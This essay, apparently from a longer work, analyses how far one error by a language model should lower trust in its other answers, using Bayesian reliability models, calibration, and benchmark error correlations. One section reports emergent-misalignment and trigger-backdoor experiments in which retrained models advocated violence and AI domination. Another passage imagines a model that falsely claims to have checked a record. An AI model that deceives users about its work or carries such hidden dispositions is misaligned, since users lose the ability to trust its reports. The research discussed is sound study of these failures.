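discount = variance of the reliability ÷ chance of an error

The variance is the average squared distance from the expected accuracy. Here it is 0.0196, and dividing it by the 12% chance of an error gives a drop of 16 points. If the biographer had instead thought the model was either 90% or 80% accurate, again with odds of 4 to 1, they would still have expected 88% of answers to be right, but one error would have lowered that figure by only 1.3 points. If they had known the accuracy was exactly 88%, one error would not have lowered it at all.

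The calculation also assumes that the model is equally reliable in every subject. If its reliability in biography is unrelated to its reliability in arithmetic, the wrong date leaves the probability that 408 is correct at 88%. If the biographer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is equally reliable in both subjects, the wrong date lowers that probability by about eight percentage points. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which trust should fall under the assumption of equal reliability, but it can't show that the assumption is true.

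### What a report reveals about its source

Philosophers have developed similar calculations for witnesses and scientific instruments. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann assume, as an idealization, that an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose readings have no connection with the facts. Applied to a language model answering yes-or-no questions, this assumption gives the harshest form of the courtroom maxim, because it makes no allowance for honest mistakes. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being reliable and otherwise says yes half the time. The user should then expect 90% of its answers to be right. After one known error, the user knows that the model is a randomizer and should expect only 50%.

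The user can also learn about the source without checking the answer. Suppose the model says yes when the biographer asks whether the clockmaker built his first clock at the age of nine, which the biographer had thought only 20% likely. A perfectly reliable model would say yes 20% of the time, and a randomizer 50% of the time. The chance that the model is reliable becomes

(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 62%

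The biographer should therefore trust the model less than before, but also find the story about the clock more likely, at about 69%. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe how the source affects belief in the claim and the claim affects trust in the source. The user risks losing trust by mistake, because a surprising answer may be true.

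Bovens and Hartmann also find that a second positive reading can make a hypothesis less likely. This happens when the instrument is probably unreliable, an unreliable instrument usually gives positive readings, and the tests are weak. The second reading is then mainly evidence that the instrument would have given a positive reading whatever the facts. Similarly, if a chatbot says yes to every leading question about the clockmaker, the biographer has reason to distrust all its answers to such questions, even before finding an error.

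Collins and colleagues compare Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by Olsson and Angere that allows every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong. Near the bottom of this range, a claim becomes evidence for its opposite, as when a buyer distrusts a used-car dealer so much that the dealer's praise counts against a car. Degrees of reliability also make it possible to account for a source's record. Suppose the biographer expects 88% accuracy and is about as sure of this as if they had checked ten answers. If a beta distribution, a standard choice, represents that uncertainty, one error lowers the expected accuracy to 80%. With the confidence that 1,000 checked answers would give, it falls only to 87.9%. A single error should therefore hardly change overall trust in a thoroughly tested model, at least on questions like those in the tests.

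Schubert and Olsson (2013), in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, consider several witnesses who are either all reliable or all unreliable, which is also how the single-source view treats a model's answers. They prove that in this case, greater coherence among the statements makes it more likely that the witnesses are reliable. They use a measure of coherence due to Shogenji, which for two statements is

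coherence = P(both are true) ÷ (P(first is true) × P(second is true))

If reliable witnesses always tell the truth, and unreliable ones make each statement independently with a probability equal to its chance of being true, then hearing the statements multiplies the odds that the witnesses are reliable by the statements' coherence. For example, if two statements each had a 10% chance of being true and a 5% chance of both being true, their coherence is 5, and odds of 4 to 1 that the witnesses are reliable become 20 to 1. If the statements contradict each other, their coherence is zero and none of the witnesses can be reliable. That conclusion is far too strong for a language model, which can give contradictory answers about a birthday and still multiply correctly.

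### Traits that spread across a model's answers

Training experiments provide the best evidence that a failing in one area can extend to others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended violence or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The retrained model also did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, so the damage extended to factual answers.

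One of the control experiments supports the courts' distinction between design and mistake. The researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o on insecure code, but this time the user in the training examples asked for it for a computer security class. This copy did not become misaligned on other questions. The wider change seems to have depended on the code being harmful to a user who hadn't asked for it, since the flaws alone were not enough to cause it.

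Other researchers produced the effect without code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) trained open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports patterns of activation inside the models that strongly affected the behaviour, including one associated with a "toxic persona". Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

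These results show that a model can have a disposition that affects its answers on many subjects, but not that an ordinary mistake is a sign of one. The researchers created the disposition by training on thousands of harmful answers, and even then most of GPT-4o's answers to other questions were acceptable. If a model without such training gives the wrong year for an obscure clockmaker's death, ignorance is a much more likely explanation. Good answers don't prove that such a disposition is absent, either. Betley and colleagues trained one version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and it gave misaligned answers to other questions almost only when the trigger was present.

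Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test also tended to do well on the others, and the researchers found evidence of a general factor of ability, similar to the one psychologists find in human test scores. Larger models tended to have more of this ability, though the gains shrank as size increased.

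This pattern describes differences between models, so its relevance depends on what the user already knows. If the biographer doesn't know whether a website's chatbot runs on a strong or a weak model, a mistake about the clockmaker makes it more likely that the model is weak, and they should expect worse translations from it too. They learn little from the mistake if they already know which model it is and how it scored on a wide range of tests. Even with a general factor, a model can perform unevenly across tasks. Claude Fable 5, for example, led in factual recall but ranked much lower at admitting ignorance.

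### Dishonesty, ignorance and admitted doubt

The main objection to lowering trust in every answer is that most of a model's errors are more like a witness's ignorance than a lie. If the date of a clockmaker's death appeared only once in the training data, or not at all, the model will probably get it wrong, but this has no effect on its ability to multiply 17 by 24. A source's dishonesty gives more reason to doubt its other answers, because a source willing to deceive can do so about anything, including the subjects it knows best.

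Even if one overall reliability affects every subject, an error on a hard question is only weak evidence about it. Suppose the 95% and 60% accuracies are averages over all kinds of questions, and that on obscure dates a reliable model is wrong 40% of the time and an unreliable one 60%. The error about 1790 lowers the chance that the model is reliable from 80% to 73%, and its expected accuracy on a typical question from 88% to about 85%. Now suppose a reliable model gets 17 × 24 wrong once in 1,000 attempts and an unreliable one once in 20. If the model had made that mistake instead, the chance that it is reliable would fall to 7%, and its expected accuracy on a typical question to about 63%. The biographer should worry much more about a mistake in easy arithmetic than about a wrong date in an obscure life.

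A hedge can be evidence about the model as a whole, even though admitting doubt is not lying. Whether it should raise or lower trust depends on whether reliable or unreliable models hedge more. Suppose that reliable models hedge 10% of their answers and unreliable ones 5%, because the unreliable ones often fail to detect when they are guessing. The hedge on 1761 then raises the chance that the model is reliable from 80% to 89%, and the expected accuracy of its other answers from 88% to 91%. If the rates were swapped, expected accuracy would fall to 83%. A user who doesn't know which kind of model hedges more has no good reason to trust the other answers less because of a hedge.

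Clear evidence of deception would be a better reason to lower trust in a model's other answers. Suppose a biographer asks a model with access to an online archive to check a parish register. The model reports that it did, but the record of its actions shows that it never opened the file. The biographer should then doubt its other reports about its own work, especially those they can't check. Their trust in its answers about history or arithmetic should probably fall less, since a model may misreport its work without giving false answers to ordinary questions. That trust should fall further if there are signs that the model knew the report was false, or if it also deceives the biographer in unrelated tasks.

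Errors on easy questions in several unrelated subjects would also be a reason to trust all of the model's answers less, even without any sign of deception, because a shared cause would be more likely than separate gaps in knowledge. The company might have switched to a weaker model, for example, or every prompt might begin with a misleading instruction. The biographer could test the second possibility by repeating the questions without the instruction. If the errors disappeared, the biographer would have reason to distrust the answers given under that instruction, but not the model's other answers.

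## The view that each answer should be judged by its own confidence

On this view, a reader should trust each answer according to the confidence the model expresses in it. If a model gives the clockmaker's biographer one date plainly, 1728, and another with a "probably", 1761, the biographer knows to check 1761 first. The doubt about 1761 is no reason to trust 1728 less, and it may be a reason to trust it more.

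### How doubt about some answers can raise trust in the rest

Suppose two models each answer ten questions about the clockmaker, and both get 80% of such answers right. One, the flat model, gives 80% confidence for all ten answers. The other, the graded model, gives 95% for five and 65% for the other five, and it is calibrated at both levels.

The flat model's confidence adds nothing to what the biographer already knew. With the graded model, they should trust five of the answers at 95% instead of 80%. They could work this out even if the model showed only its doubts. If it averages eight right answers in ten and five are marked 65%, the accuracy of the other five must be

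(8 − 5 × 0.65) ÷ 5 = 95%

The discount on each of those five answers is therefore minus 15 percentage points. The biographer can also use the doubts to find more errors with the same number of checks.

This calculation works only if the biographer knows the model's average accuracy on such questions. Otherwise, five doubtful answers might mean that this clockmaker is unusually obscure and that the model will get fewer than eight right.

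According to *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013), DeGroot and Fienberg called the graded model's advantage "refinement". Höltgen (2026) makes the related point in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that people can use calibrated predictions to learn how many of a set of events will happen, but not which ones. That is enough only for someone who cares equally about all the events. If a wrong birth year would ruin the biography and a wrong apprenticeship date would not, the biographer needs confidence that is calibrated for birth years in particular.

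An experiment with 210 people suggests that well-placed doubts help. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed participants recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place but could not see the result. When the AI described the piece it had placed, participants accepted 57% of its wrong moves and 79% of its correct ones. The researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, then added hedges to about half of those. Other participants, who saw these versions, accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of correct ones. The hedges therefore only slightly reduced trust in the correct moves, none of which were hedged.

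### When confidence in one answer adds nothing about another

The view gives the right advice about a hedge on answer A if the model's confidence in A adds nothing to what its confidence in answer B already shows about B:

P(B is right | confidence in B, confidence in A) = P(B is right | confidence in B)

For example, the condition holds for birth years that a model gives with 80% confidence if they are right equally often whether the model was sure or doubtful about the person's year of death.

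Ordinary calibration, which statisticians call marginal calibration, does not guarantee this. It requires only that 80% of those birth years are right overall. Suppose a model is more doubtful about the year of death when a person is obscure, but always states 80% for the year of birth:

| Confidence in year of death | Birth years given at 80% | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 |
| 60% | 100 | 70 |
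| Both groups | 200 | 160 |

The model's 80% confidence in birth years is calibrated, since 160 of the 200 are right. But a biographer who sees that the model is only 60% confident in the year of death should be 70% confident in the birth year.

Joint calibration rules this out. It requires answers given 80% confidence to be right 80% of the time within every combination of confidence levels, so both sides of the condition equal the stated confidence in B. The condition can also hold without calibration. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in its birth years but gets 70% of them right, regardless of how sure it is about anything else. The biographer should then read every 90% as 70%, but still ignore the doubt about the year of death when judging the birth year.

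Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an extreme example of the gap between the two kinds of calibration, as part of a method for finding miscalibration without an answer key. A model answers two questions, whether A is true and whether "not A" is true. The two cases below are equally common:

| Probability given to A | Probability given to "not A" | Is "not A" true? |
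|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | No |
| 0% | 50% | Yes |

The model is always right about A. Its 50% for "not A" is also calibrated, because "not A" is true half the time. Its marginal calibration error is therefore zero. Its joint calibration error is 25 percentage points, the average of zero for A and 50 for "not A". A user who judged "not A" by its own confidence would give it a 50% chance of being true, although the model's answer about A already shows whether it is.

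Forecasting researchers have a similar requirement for several forecasters. Strähl and Ziegel (2015) show in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that this requirement is stricter than ordinary calibration. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes Feinberg and Stewart's test, which compares forecasts with outcomes separately for each combination of forecasts. Applying such a test to a model's confidence in many answers would take a great deal of data, because ten answers with three possible confidence levels each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A researcher would probably have to use a summary instead, such as the number of hedges in a reply.

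An answer's own confidence often seems to leave out relevant information. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) took answers about computer security that had 70% to 80% confidence and grouped them by the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Confidence was too high in some groups and too low in others, which a single average would partly hide. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing confidence scores ignore the model's past performance on similar questions, and adds that record to its own estimates. If the biographer has already checked the model's dates for other clockmakers, they have a similar record to use.

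Joint calibration also covers only a model's stated confidence, not the later discovery that an answer was wrong. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two agents who predict the tosses of a possibly biased coin. Both give each toss a one-third chance of tails, so checking their predictions for single tosses could not distinguish them before they see a result. One treats the tosses as independent, while the other thinks the coin always lands on the same side. After a single tails, the first still gives the next toss a one-third chance of tails, while the second is certain of it.

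A model that states 67% confidence in each of two dates may get them wrong separately or always together, and its confidence would be jointly calibrated in both cases. When judging one date, the biographer could then ignore a hedge on the other, but not necessarily a proven error in it.

### Uneven ability

Judging answers separately makes more sense if failure at one task is weak evidence about other tasks. Language models succeed at some very hard tasks and fail at some easy ones, a pattern researchers call jagged. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* contrasts the models with people, whose skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones.

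*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on well-known mathematics and logic puzzles and on trivially easy versions of them. The models did very well on the originals but tended to fail the easy versions, often in ways that suggested they had memorized the originals. This weakens the argument that an error on an easy question is strong evidence of general unreliability. That argument depends on reliable models almost never getting the question wrong, but a question that is easy for people may not be easy for a model.

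More recent models still show the pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind test of easy questions mentioned earlier, which has 136 groups of four closely related prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, while human volunteers averaged 90.8% on one question from each group. But the chance that these models would answer all four prompts in a group correctly, four times each, averaged only 85.8%.

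That figure is lower than the single-attempt scores but higher than it would be if errors were spread evenly. A model with 97% accuracy and evenly spread errors would get all 16 attempts right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), so the models must have failed repeatedly on some prompts and rarely on the rest. If a model always failed the same 3% of prompts, and these were scattered at random among the groups, it would pass about 89% of groups (0.97⁴). Repeated failure on particular prompts is therefore enough to explain the result, even if failing one prompt doesn't make a model more likely to fail its close variants.

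The test probably overstates how often models fail ordinary easy questions, because its makers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts included an image. A model's misreading of one picture is some reason to doubt its reading of other pictures, but a much weaker reason to doubt its arithmetic.

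Uneven ability also makes success less informative. If the biographer finds that ten of a model's translations are right, they have learned little about whether its dates are right. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to use if people can't tell where it is reliable. Its confidence in each answer could help them tell, if that confidence is informative.

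### When the confidence scores don't work

Confidence scores can be badly wrong. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that a Qwen model assigned more than 99% confidence to its answers on 68.9% of English medical questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. Rescaling the scores removed most of the calibration error but did not necessarily make them useful. For another model, Jais, the rescaled confidence for 77% of the English questions fell into two narrow bands around 27% to 35%, close to the accuracy of guessing. Scores like these would hardly help a biographer choose which answers to check.

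Newer models do not always give informative confidence scores either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could recognize a young author's answer. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence correlated at only 0.12 with whether it was right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. But this was a single unusual task. On 12,032 exam questions, *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) found that DeepSeek-v3.2 gave its chosen option an average probability of 55% when it was right and 25% when it was wrong.

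The biographer may therefore be unsure whether a model's scores mean anything. Suppose they know that it gets 80% of its answers right and that it states 95% on half of them and 65% on the other half. They think there is an 80% chance that the scores are informative, meaning that answers at each level are right as often as stated. Otherwise, 80% of answers are right at both levels. If an answer at 95% then proves wrong, Bayes' rule gives

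new odds that the scores are informative = 4 × (0.05 ÷ 0.20) = 1

| What the biographer has found | Chance that the scores are informative | Trust in another 95% answer | Trust in another 65% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 92% | 68% |
| An error at 95% | 50% | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| An error at 65% | 87.5% | 93% | 67% |

After the confident error, the biographer should trust other high-confidence answers less and low-confidence ones more. They have lost trust in the scores, but their average trust in the answers stays at 80%. An error at 65% confidence makes the scores slightly more credible, because low-confidence answers should often be wrong. If the biographer were also unsure of the model's overall accuracy, a confident error could lower their average trust too.

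Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, use a formula that separates these two kinds of trust:

log-odds of trust in an answer = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

Here b is the user's baseline trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. Someone who takes confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1, while someone who ignores it has w = 0. In the table, the confident error lowers w, because it narrows the gap between trust in 95% answers and trust in 65% answers.

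People can learn to make such corrections. Li and Steyvers asked 200 participants to judge from an AI's confidence whether each of its answers was right, and told them the result each time. With an overconfident AI, the participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. The biographer will rarely get feedback on every answer, and overconfidence can be hard to notice. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which only 26% of participants who used an overconfident AI recognized this.

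Badly placed hedges can also do harm. Poelitz and colleagues tested a version of their puzzle messages in which the hedges depended on the AI's own uncertainty, which predicted its errors poorly. The hedges appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Participants accepted those 13 correct moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves had no hedge. Acceptance of the wrong moves left unhedged rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The samples are small, but they suggest that people may take the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

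Even when a model expresses doubt in the right place, this helps only if the user acts on it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the uncertain words made participants agree with the chatbot more often. Showing its uncertainty about each step of its reasoning made them check fewer outside sources. None of the displays reliably improved their accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard.

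### The incentive against hedging

If users trust all of a model's answers less whenever it hedges, companies that want their models trusted have a reason to train them not to hedge. In the two-model example, the graded model would lose trust because of its five doubtful answers, while the equally accurate flat model would not. The graded model's maker could avoid this by having it state 80% confidence in every answer. Users would then trust it more but find fewer of its errors when they checked.

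Training can already discourage hedging. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. They propose changing how the most influential existing tests are scored instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

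Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They put phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of some answers and compared the scores. All five reward models they tested scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained on such scores could learn to leave out hedges even when doubt was justified.

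Fein and colleagues partly corrected the bias by removing a direction in the reward models' activations that corresponded to hedging. The reward models then tended to score plain answers higher on questions where they could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers higher where they could not.

Rewarding every hedge would create the opposite problem, because a model could then gain trust by doubting everything. The Brier score, where lower is better, avoids both incentives. The graded model's expected score is 0.1375, compared with 0.16 for the flat model and 0.1825 for a model that states 65% on every answer and gets 80% right. The biographer can apply the same standard by checking whether errors turn up where the model expressed doubt. If they checked 20 of the graded model's 65% answers and 20 of its 95% answers, they should expect about seven errors in the first group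 and one in the second.

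## The view that trust should fall only where errors share a cause

On this view, doubt about one answer should lower trust in another only as far as the two tend to be wrong together. The error correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if errors on the two questions are unrelated and 1 if the answers are always both right or both wrong. Judging each answer alone assumes that ρ is 0 for every pair, while lowering trust in every other answer assumes the same positive ρ for every pair.

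### How large the discount should be

Suppose a model answers two questions, A and B, and has the same chance, μ, of getting each one right. If errors were unrelated, it would get both right with probability μ². A positive correlation makes that more likely:

P(A and B are both right) = μ² + ρμ(1 − μ)

B is right with probability μ in total, so the rest of that probability belongs to cases where B is right and A is wrong:

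P(B is right and A is wrong) = μ − μ² − ρμ(1 − μ) = μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

Dividing by the chance that A is wrong, 1 − μ, gives the trust that B deserves after the user finds an error in A:

P(B is right | A is wrong) = μ(1 − ρ)

The discount is therefore ρμ. A simpler way to picture this is that, with probability ρ, the two answers must be right or wrong together, and otherwise they are independent. If A is wrong, B has no chance of being right in the first case and its usual chance, μ, in the second.

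Often the user has only a reason to doubt A. Let c be the chance that A is right, given the doubt. If A is right, B is right with probability μ + ρ(1 − μ), and if A is wrong, with probability μ(1 − ρ). Weighting these by c and 1 − c gives

P(B is right | doubt about A) = μ − ρ(μ − c)

For a model that gets 80% of such questions right, the results are:

| What the user learns about A | Trust in B if ρ = 0.05 | Trust in B if ρ = 0.3 |
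|---|---|---|
| A is wrong | 76% | 56% |
| A has a 50% chance of being right | 78.5% | 71% |
| A is right | 81% | 86% |

Doubt about A is a weaker reason to distrust B than a proven error in A, and it is no reason at all unless the model's confidence in A, c, is below its average, μ. If a model that averages 80% says it is 80% sure of A, the user has no new reason to distrust B.

The formula for doubt assumes that doubt about A affects B only through whether A is correct, and this assumption can be wrong. A hedge on the workshop date may indicate that the model has little information about the clockmaker, which would be a reason to doubt its answer for his year of birth even if 1761 is right. The discount should then be larger than the formula gives.

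Both formulas also assume that the model gives no useful confidence for B. If the model already gives B a low probability because the clockmaker is obscure, subtracting more for the hedge on A counts his obscurity twice. With joint calibration, the user could ignore the hedge, but a proven error in A might still be a reason to trust B less.

In the earlier calculation with a reliable and an unreliable model, one error lowered trust from 88% to 72%. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.19 for every pair of answers. The disagreement between the views is therefore partly about numbers that researchers can measure.

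### Estimating ρ from published tests

Many tests ask several questions about each passage of text, and their results show whether errors gather in particular passages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to allow for this when calculating the standard error of a score, which is a measure of how much the score would vary if the testers had drawn different questions. The naive formula treats every question as independent evidence. The clustered formula adds a term for each pair of questions about the same passage:

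(score on one question − average score) × (score on the other − average score)

The term is positive when the model does worse than average on both questions or better than average on both. If errors tend to fall in the same passages, the sum of these terms is positive and the clustered standard error is larger than the naive one.

The gap between the two reveals ρ. Suppose each passage has m questions and a single score has variance σ². The total score on a passage has variance mσ² if errors are unrelated, and mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² if each pair has correlation ρ. Dividing the second by the first gives

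(clustered error ÷ naive error)² ≈ 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Miller reports both errors for Anthropic models on three tests. RACE-H and DROP consist of questions about passages, and MGSM contains the same school mathematics problems in different languages. The last two columns below are calculated from Miller's figures using the formulas above.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Questions per group | Clustered ÷ naive | ρ | Trust after one error, starting from 80% |
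|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 73% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 58% |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 37% |

The figure for DROP is probably too high. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the approximation is for groups of equal size. When sizes vary, large groups contribute more pairs than the average size suggests, so the formula overstates ρ. DROP also gives partial credit, so its ρ describes scores rather than plain errors. Even so, two reading comprehension tests can evidently have very different correlations.

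Correlations are highest between questions that are near-copies of each other. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants of the questions based on each rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions based on the same rule was between 0.87 and 0.91, and the whole test carried only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 between mathematics problems made from the same template, using a small model with 1.5 billion weights. Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the random variation, so the correlation between single answers would be lower.

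Loosely related questions have far lower correlations. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can resolve issues in real software, and draws its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu analysed the results of 129 systems and found a median correlation of only 0.034 between tasks from the same repository. Much of that came from some repositories having harder tasks, and the median fell to 0.012 when difficulty was taken into account.

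Whether to count difficulty depends on what the user already knew. If the biographer expects obscure dates to be hard, μ should already be low for them, and ρ should cover only what makes errors occur together among equally hard questions. If ρ is measured across easy and hard questions together, the biographer will lower trust in 1728 twice for the same difficulty. Qiu warns against a related mistake, which is to treat a good fit as evidence of a common source, because any grouping that accounts for some of the variation will fit. When he grouped problems from another mathematics test by subject and difficulty, the formula gave a ρ of 0.40 and predicted the spread of scores fairly well, although the problems in a group had no common source.

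Agreement between answers can also be mistaken for correlation between errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines models that judge the same response several times. A perfect judge always accepts correct responses and rejects incorrect ones, so its verdicts on a mix of the two are strongly correlated even though it makes no errors. Two reasoning models appeared to have much higher correlations than the others on such a mix, but the difference vanished when the researchers analysed correct and incorrect responses separately.

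### Learning from a few checked answers

The standard-error method needs a large test, while a biographer may have checked only two or three facts about each person. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve.) For grouped questions they recommend a Bayesian model with four parts:

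1. The language model has an overall accuracy, θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1.
2. A number d determines how much accuracy varies between passages. If d is large, accuracy is nearly the same on all of them. If d is small, the model does very well on some and very badly on others.
3. Each passage has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), so that the average across passages is θ.
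4. Each answer about a passage is right with a probability equal to that passage's accuracy.

In this model, the correlation between two answers about the same passage is ρ = 1 ÷ (1 + d). The same reasoning works if each group is a person instead of a passage. If the biographer knows θ and d, and has found s right and f wrong answers about the clockmaker, the chance that another answer about him is right is

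(dθ + s) ÷ (d + s + f)

After a single error this equals θ(1 − ρ), as before, but the formula also handles longer records. With θ at 80% and ρ at 0.3, d is about 2.3, and trust falls to 56% after one error and to 43% after two. One error and one right answer leave it at 66%. Four right answers and one error return trust to 80% whatever ρ is, because one error in five is the expected rate at 80% accuracy.

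The biographer usually won't know θ or d. Bowyer and colleagues start with a range of plausible values for each, draw many pairs at random, and weight each pair by how well it predicts the number of right answers in every group. In their simulations, this was the only method tested whose error bars contained the true accuracy about as often as intended across different sample sizes. They generated the simulated data from the same model, which gave the method an advantage.

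Their starting range for d also assumes strong clustering. It implies only about a 10% chance that ρ is below 0.3, and practically no chance that ρ is as low as 0.05. This range may suit questions about a single passage, but someone grouping answers by a broad field such as history should start with larger values of d.

### Subjects that a model knows little about

An unfamiliar subject is the most obvious shared cause of errors in a biography. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tested whether a model's accuracy about a person or thing can be predicted from the name alone. They collected 3,472 subjects, with about five questions on each. They gave models the words "This document describes" followed by the subject's name, and recorded the activations at the end of the name, about three quarters of the way through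 the layers. They trained a probe on these activations to predict the share of questions the model would get right.

The probe's predictions for subjects it was not trained on correlated with the model's accuracy at between 0.58 and 0.68, depending on the model. The subject's popularity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page, correlated with accuracy at no more than 0.32. (These correlations compare a prediction with a subject's average accuracy, so they are not values of ρ.) Popularity therefore accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between subjects, and the probe for between a third and nearly half.

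The biographer can judge how obscure the clockmaker is, but can't see how much the model learned about him. The model may have learned far more about one person than about another who is equally obscure. An error about the clockmaker is evidence that the model learned little about him, so it should lower trust in the other dates it gives for him, even if the biographer had already allowed for his obscurity.

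A training experiment supports the idea that a model that knows one fact about a subject is likely to know others. Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about a single subject, and repeated this for 20 subjects. Accuracy on questions about the chosen subject rose by 16 percentage points on average, and the probe's score for it rose by 18. The probe's score was also lower for subjects on which models hedged more often. A hedge about the clockmaker may therefore partly reflect how little the model knows about him in general, and in that case the formula for doubt gives too small a discount.

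The probe can't identify which facts about a subject a model lacks. It might predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, without showing that the model can't name his military academy. The models in the study are also old, from GPT-2 to LLaMA2 and Vicuna. Newer models get more facts right, but the experiment gives no reason to expect their remaining errors to be spread evenly across subjects.

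Some errors share a cause that operates across many subjects. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed particular films, who performed particular songs and where basketball players were born. Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), depending on the question set, were better known than the correct ones. This tendency was strongest for players' birthplaces, where accuracy was lowest and the wrong answers repeated the same cities so often that only 13% were distinct.

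Suppose a model places many obscure craftsmen in London. Finding that one of them came from somewhere else should lower trust in "London" for the others. It should lower trust much less for a craftsman whom the model places in a small village, since popularity would not explain that answer.

The model's confidence may give little protection against this kind of error. For films and songs, Ni and colleagues found that models gave wrong answers higher token probabilities when the answer appeared with the question's subject in more Wikipedia articles. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family showed the same pattern. When the researchers added measures of popularity to the confidence estimate, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 77% to 25% across their models and tests. A biographer with an obscure subject could make a cruder version of this correction by checking famous names and places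 first.

### Earlier errors in the same conversation

Errors can also share a cause unrelated to their subject, because an early mistake stays in the text the model uses to compute its later replies.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a simple task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong.

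The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it was separate from the general decline in long conversations. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. One likely reason is that training rewards models for continuing a text plausibly, which can mean adding more mistakes to a text that is already full of them.

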